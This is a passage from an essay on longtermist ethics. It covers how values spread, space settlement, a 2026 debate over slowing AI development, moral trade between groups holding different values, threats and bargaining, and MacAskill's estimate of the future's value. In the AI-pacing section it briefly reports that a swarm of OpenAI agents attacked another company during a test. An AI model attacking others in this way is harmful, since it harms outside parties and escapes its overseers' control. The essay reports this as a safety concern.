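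Selection can also be more hopeful, because patient altruists can gain influence by saving more than other people. In the earlier example, this took them from 1% of all wealth to half of it in about 240 years. But their advantage depends on not spending. If an altruist earns 5% a year and gives away 3% of her fortune each year to relieve present suffering, her fortune grows at only 2%, and her share of wealth shrinks relative to that of people whose wealth grows at 3%.

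She also needs courts and governments to respect her property the whole time. With a 1% chance of confiscation each year, only about 9% of such fortunes would survive for 240 years. Saving therefore gives patient altruists influence in a long, peaceful period with secure property, but it would help them least where competition is violent.

### Ideas that spread because they are catchy

Even without a tyrant or a faster-growing rival, a civilisation's values could come to depend on which ideas spread most easily. An idea spreads if each person who adopts it persuades, on average, more than one other person before giving it up. Suppose each believer in either of two moral views tells 40 people about it. If one view rests on a careful argument that takes an hour to follow and persuades 2% of listeners, each believer wins over 0.8 people on average, and the view slowly dies out. A slogan that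 persuades 5% wins over two people per believer and keeps spreading.

Being true helps a view spread only if it makes people more likely to adopt or keep that view. Many other qualities can have the same effect. A view may be flattering or frightening, include an instruction to recruit others, or treat doubt as a sin. Chain letters survived for decades mainly because they included instructions to copy them.

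More intelligence would make people harder to fool, but it would also make persuaders more effective. AI could test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that convinced the most people. Well-designed deliberation could help better arguments win, and Fishkin's meetings show that suitable procedures already exist on a small scale. But a civilisation would have to keep choosing these procedures despite competition from catchier ideas, including the claim that such procedures waste time.

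### Settling space before agreement

Distance would make disagreements much harder to resolve. The nearest star system is just over four light years away, so people there would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so settlements on opposite sides could wait 200,000 years for a reply, which is too long to hold a debate or a vote.

Separate settlements would also keep changing. If reflection is like a random walk, they would end up with different values even if they had started with the same ones. A settlement that later discovered a terrible moral mistake could warn the others but would have no practical way to make them stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes DiGiovanni making this point about efforts to reduce severe suffering.

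Settlers could agree on rules before they left and have AIs enforce them everywhere. That would preserve coordination by locking in the first generation's agreement, so it would help only if the agreement was good or left room for later correction. Waiting would avoid the problem and lose only a very small share of the reachable galaxies, but someone would have to prevent early launches. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but not from sending probes to other stars.

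### The 2026 debate about pacing AI

A recent proposal to slow AI development is a small test of whether rivals can agree to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei asked AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to help build better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. He wanted the time mainly to make AI safer, but added that it would also allow more public deliberation about how people use AI.

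MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection would last at least 5,000 times as long as the pause. The pause should also be easier to arrange than a long reflection, which would have to restrain everyone. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and they need enormous amounts of hardware to do it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both governments had the worry Stocker describes, that a rival would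 gain by not waiting.

The companies have since taken some steps. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

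*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The pause changes little in his model because the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

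Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods, during which a company isn't allowed to use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

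Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a company has waited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released several new models between the two essays. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that one group found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Embedded evaluators could help, since a group is more likely to wait if it can see that the others are waiting.

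Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Unlike Amodei, they did not ask for legislation, as Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* observes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own race to build superintelligence encourages others to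 race.

Rivals who agree about a danger, and have a strong interest in avoiding it, have so far managed delays of only weeks. A long reflection would require far more people to wait far longer, for benefits most of them would never see. Three months of debate can't show that this is impossible, and Ord places the long reflection after humanity has become safe, when the pressure to race might be much weaker.

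The gap matters less if AIs can do much of the reflecting, because many fast copies could do more thinking in an extra year or two than a single philosopher could in 10,000 years. People would still need time to examine and debate the results. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and the pace of progress. These might provide some of that time, but they don't require anyone to use it for moral questions.

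## Can trade between moral views replace agreement?

Even with plenty of time, most people may never reflect carefully on their values, and those who do may not agree. The future could still go well if people who want different things can bargain. A minority that has reflected well could get much of what it wants without persuading anyone to share its values.

Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both now think the world is slightly better, and neither has changed their mind. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines moral trade as an exchange of goods or services after which each side thinks the world has improved, or that it has better met its moral obligations. In ordinary trade, each side only has to think it is better off itself.

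### The galaxy example

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people have common-sense values and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority's utopia fits inside the Milky Way, whereas the utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. So the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy they can reach. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so the utilitarians give up only one part in 20 billion of what they wanted.

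Suppose the utilitarians have 1% of the power, and that without a deal each group would get a proportional share of every galaxy. The utilitarians would then achieve about 1% of what they want. If they swap their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of everything else, they achieve nearly 100%, and the majority gets all of the only galaxy it cares about. The majority could demand more, such as the nearest million galaxies as well, and the utilitarians would lose only another 0.005%.

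Trade can also work when groups differ about timing or risk, or when the same use of resources suits both. If some people value only bliss and others mainly wisdom, they might build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

### When both sides want everything

The galaxy deal works because the majority's values level off. Once the majority has a good enough civilisation in one galaxy, it gains almost nothing from more galaxies. The utilitarians' values are linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much to them. If both groups had linear values, neither could give up galaxies with so little loss.

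Two groups with linear values and equal power can each get 50% of what they want by splitting the galaxies. Cooperating is better only if they can find a mixed use of resources that each group considers more than half as good as its own ideal. Even a perfect mixture would only double what each gets. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such mixtures are unlikely when each side's ideal is very specific. Similar values don't help much either. Two people who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

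Linear preferences may become common if people grow rich enough to satisfy all their other wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people with linear preferences. That is a larger share than they have of the whole population, but each altruist would still be competing for galaxies with about 99 other people, and altruists might disagree among themselves about what is good.

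Some people would rather fight for everything than accept an equal split. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much to her as all of it, so she would prefer a 50% chance of getting it all. He thinks such people are rare.

### Moral public goods

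Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could work well among people with linear values. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that few want enough to pay for alone.

Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each can fill it with copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with a flourishing civilisation, which everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a galaxy of her own copies at 1,000 and any galaxy with a flourishing civilisation at 1. If they act alone, each will choose copies and get 1,000. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better by her own standards, even though they are all very selfish.

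The agreement benefits its participants only if more than 1,000 people take part. A dictator with the same preferences would fill every galaxy with copies of himself. This is a reason to spread power widely, if people can coordinate.

Coordinating is difficult because each person would like the others to keep the agreement while she breaks it. If she alone makes copies, she gets 1,000 from her own galaxy and 999,999 from the rest, which is more than she gets by cooperating. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would void it. If each of a million people had a 99.9999% chance of signing, the chance that all of them would sign is only about 37%. If the contract needs only 90% of them, most people can expect it to succeed or fail whatever they do, so they have little reason to sign. People might even alter their own minds to stop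 caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute to it.

Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Societies fund most public goods this way today, but a government able to tax distant galaxies would attract people who wanted to seize power. The essay also considers cooperation with beings we can never contact. If many of them reason as we do, our contributing to a shared good is evidence that they contribute too. This would remove the temptation to leave it to others, and might persuade even a dictator to contribute, but only one who accepted a disputed theory of rational choice.

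The result also depends on people's preferences. Many people seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, and they rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. If that continues, they won't spend more on moral goods even if those goods become a million times cheaper. If people can't coordinate, spreading wealth more widely can reduce spending on shared goods, because one rich person runs out of selfish wants sooner than a thousand poorer people with the same total wealth.

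People may also agree on a poor goal. Someone who values her own nation's benefit 100 times as much as the world's would rather work with a billion fellow nationalists to benefit their nation than with ten billion people of all nations to benefit the world. People might also pool their resources to punish wrongdoers cruelly. Moral trade gives people more of what they want, but reflection still matters because it can change what they want.

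### What trade requires

Trade requires people to be able to rely on one another's promises. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very advanced AI to make contracts almost impossible to break and to find good bargains that people would miss. But somebody would still have to check what happened in distant galaxies, and Tomasik points out that settlers who had broken their promises could destroy the inspectors. He suggests settling each galaxy with members of every faction so that they could restrain one another. It would be simplest to agree on how to divide the galaxies before anyone sends out probes, though the settlers' values might later drift away from the agreement.

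Power also has to be dispersed widely enough for people with good values to have some of it. If one person in 1,000 holds the best moral view, ten rulers chosen at random have about a 1% chance of including one, while an assembly of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Rulers aren't chosen at random, and ruthless people are more likely to win power.

Votes alone would not protect a minority, because a majority could ban something it hardly values but the minority values above everything else. In his summary of the argument, Will MacAskill compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might regard as a ban on the best things they could buy.

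Finally, somebody has to want the good as such, or nobody will bargain for the best futures. Trade among people who want only status and copies of themselves would give them more of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that selfish people often help others by accident, as Adam Smith's butcher and baker did. People with almost any aim will also acquire knowledge, which may be good in itself. But people usually get far more of something when they want it for its own sake, as a book collector ends up with more books than someone who only wants to be well read. Those who want the good as such could be a very small minority, perhaps one person in a million.

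### Threats

The ability to make binding promises also makes threats more dangerous. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating an enormous number of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Bob would prefer that Alice didn't exist, whether he refuses and the animals suffer or he gives in and she spends the resources on things he considers worthless.

Even rare threats can cancel the gains from trade if bad things matter much more than good ones. Suppose that without trade, people who hold a certain moral view would get 5 units of what they value and nothing they consider bad. With trade they get 90 units, but some people also carry out threats that produce 1 unit of suffering. If suffering and good things count equally, the future's value rises from +5 to +89. If suffering counts ten times as much, the value still rises to +80, but if suffering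 counts a hundred times as much, the value falls to −10. For someone who thinks no amount of good can make up for extreme suffering, the 85 extra units don't help at all.

People with suffering-focused views are also attractive targets for threats, because a threat to cause suffering works best on those who care most about preventing it. They could lose a great deal even if nobody carried out a threat, since they might make concessions each time to prevent the suffering. Decent people in general have this disadvantage if they are less willing than others to make threats.

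The damage threats would do also depends on how a view adds up good and bad. Suppose that, on a view where value levels off, a perfect society around one star is worth 50 and no amount of good is worth more than 100. People settle all 10²² stars within reach, and around one of them they create misery as bad as the perfect society is good. If the view values the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 100 and the misery −50, for a total of about 50. If it subtracts the misery from the good first, the total stays close to 100, because the misery cancels only one star's worth of good.

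The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts on whether trade would produce a "mostly great" future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best feasible future.

| The correct moral view | If people prevent threats | If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off, subtracts bad from good first, and doesn't weigh bad heavily | Likely | Likely |
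| The same, but weighs bad heavily | Likely | Unlikely |
| Levels off and values good and bad separately | Likely | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless it happens to fit well with other views | Uncertain at best, and unlikely if it weighs bad heavily |

The "likely" in the third row seems too generous. If misery around one star in 10²² is enough to halve the value of the future, misery from accidents or neglect would do as much harm as misery from threats, and preventing threats would remove only one of these causes.

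Nobody knows how common threats would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it because discussing threats can make them more likely. They doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. Tobias Baumann suggested that an agent could adopt a "surrogate goal" by coming to care just as much about preventing something harmless. Blackmailers would then threaten the harmless thing instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. This might protect an AI whose goals others could inspect, but a person would find it much harder to prove she had such a goal.

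### Tomasik on compromise

Tomasik illustrates the general case for compromise with two groups racing to control the first AI as capable as a human. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has an even chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value is 50. But the ecologists may care more about species and majestic animals than about the number of insects. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If both groups value this outcome at 60, each gets a guaranteed 60 instead of an expected 50.

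Tomasik applies the same reasoning to space. He expects colonisation to increase suffering, but thinks that people who want to prevent suffering have very little chance of stopping it. He would rather they let others spread into space in exchange for stronger safeguards, such as commitments not to seed planets with wild animals or run simulations that contain suffering. If colonisation would cause 100 units of suffering, and opposing it has a 1% chance of preventing them all, opposition prevents 1 unit on average. A deal that would remove a fifth of the suffering, with a 50% chance that the other side keeps its word, prevents 10. Tomasik also sees about a 30% chance that colonisation would reduce suffering, and compromise avoids the mistake of blocking it in that case.

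A group with so little chance of winning can't demand much. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power, however unfair that is. His proposal is promising mainly because the colonisers might have to give up very little to adopt some of the safeguards. It would do less about suffering that is profitable, and it helps animals and digital minds only to the extent that someone with bargaining power cares about them.

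He also argues that groups with different values meet again and again, which makes cooperation worthwhile. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another, and the most successful were never the first to stop cooperating. But this incentive weakens once the colonisers' probes have left, because the other side can no longer do much if the colonisers break their promises. The safeguards would have to be built into the probes before launch.

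People already make many political compromises, but some apparently obvious moral trades don't happen. In 2008 Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should take some of the money they spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik knew of no organisation that arranged this. Better contracts wouldn't remove several possible obstacles. Each side may think its money is more effective than the other's, or donors may mainly want to show which side they are on. People also tend to become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers them money, though they may do so in return for a concession on another sacred value.

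### MacAskill's revised estimate

In *What We Owe the Future*, Will MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. Early versions of these arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%, which his summary gives as his best guess. He thinks the prospect of trade puts the figure comfortably above 1% if we set aside risks of astronomical suffering, which he admits is "a big caveat".

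The estimate is the average value of many possible futures, not the probability of a good one. It is given as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, which MacAskill defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An average of 7% could mean that every future is worth 7% of the best, or that there is a 7% chance of the best future and nothing of value otherwise. It could also mean a 25% chance of the best future, an 18% chance of one as bad as the best is good, and nothing of value otherwise. We would want to take very different precautions in each case, and someone with a suffering-focused view would give the last case a large negative value.

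People could live well even in a future that scores a low percentage. On a linear view, 5% of the best feasible future could be a billion galaxies full of flourishing people. Different moral views also measure value differently, so anyone unsure which view is right needs a common scale before averaging their percentages, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

The estimate is more useful for comparing priorities. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that a surviving future is worth 10% of the best. Making survival certain would then add 2 percentage points of value (0.2 × 10), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 (0.8 × 90), or 36 times as much. The ratio is 76 if a surviving future is worth 5% of the best, and nearly 400 at his old estimate of 1%. His revision therefore makes preventing extinction look five to eleven times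 as important, relative to improving the future, as it did before.

These ratios compare only the size of the two problems. MacAskill thinks improving a surviving future is probably harder to make progress on, so he concludes only that the two problems are of roughly similar priority.
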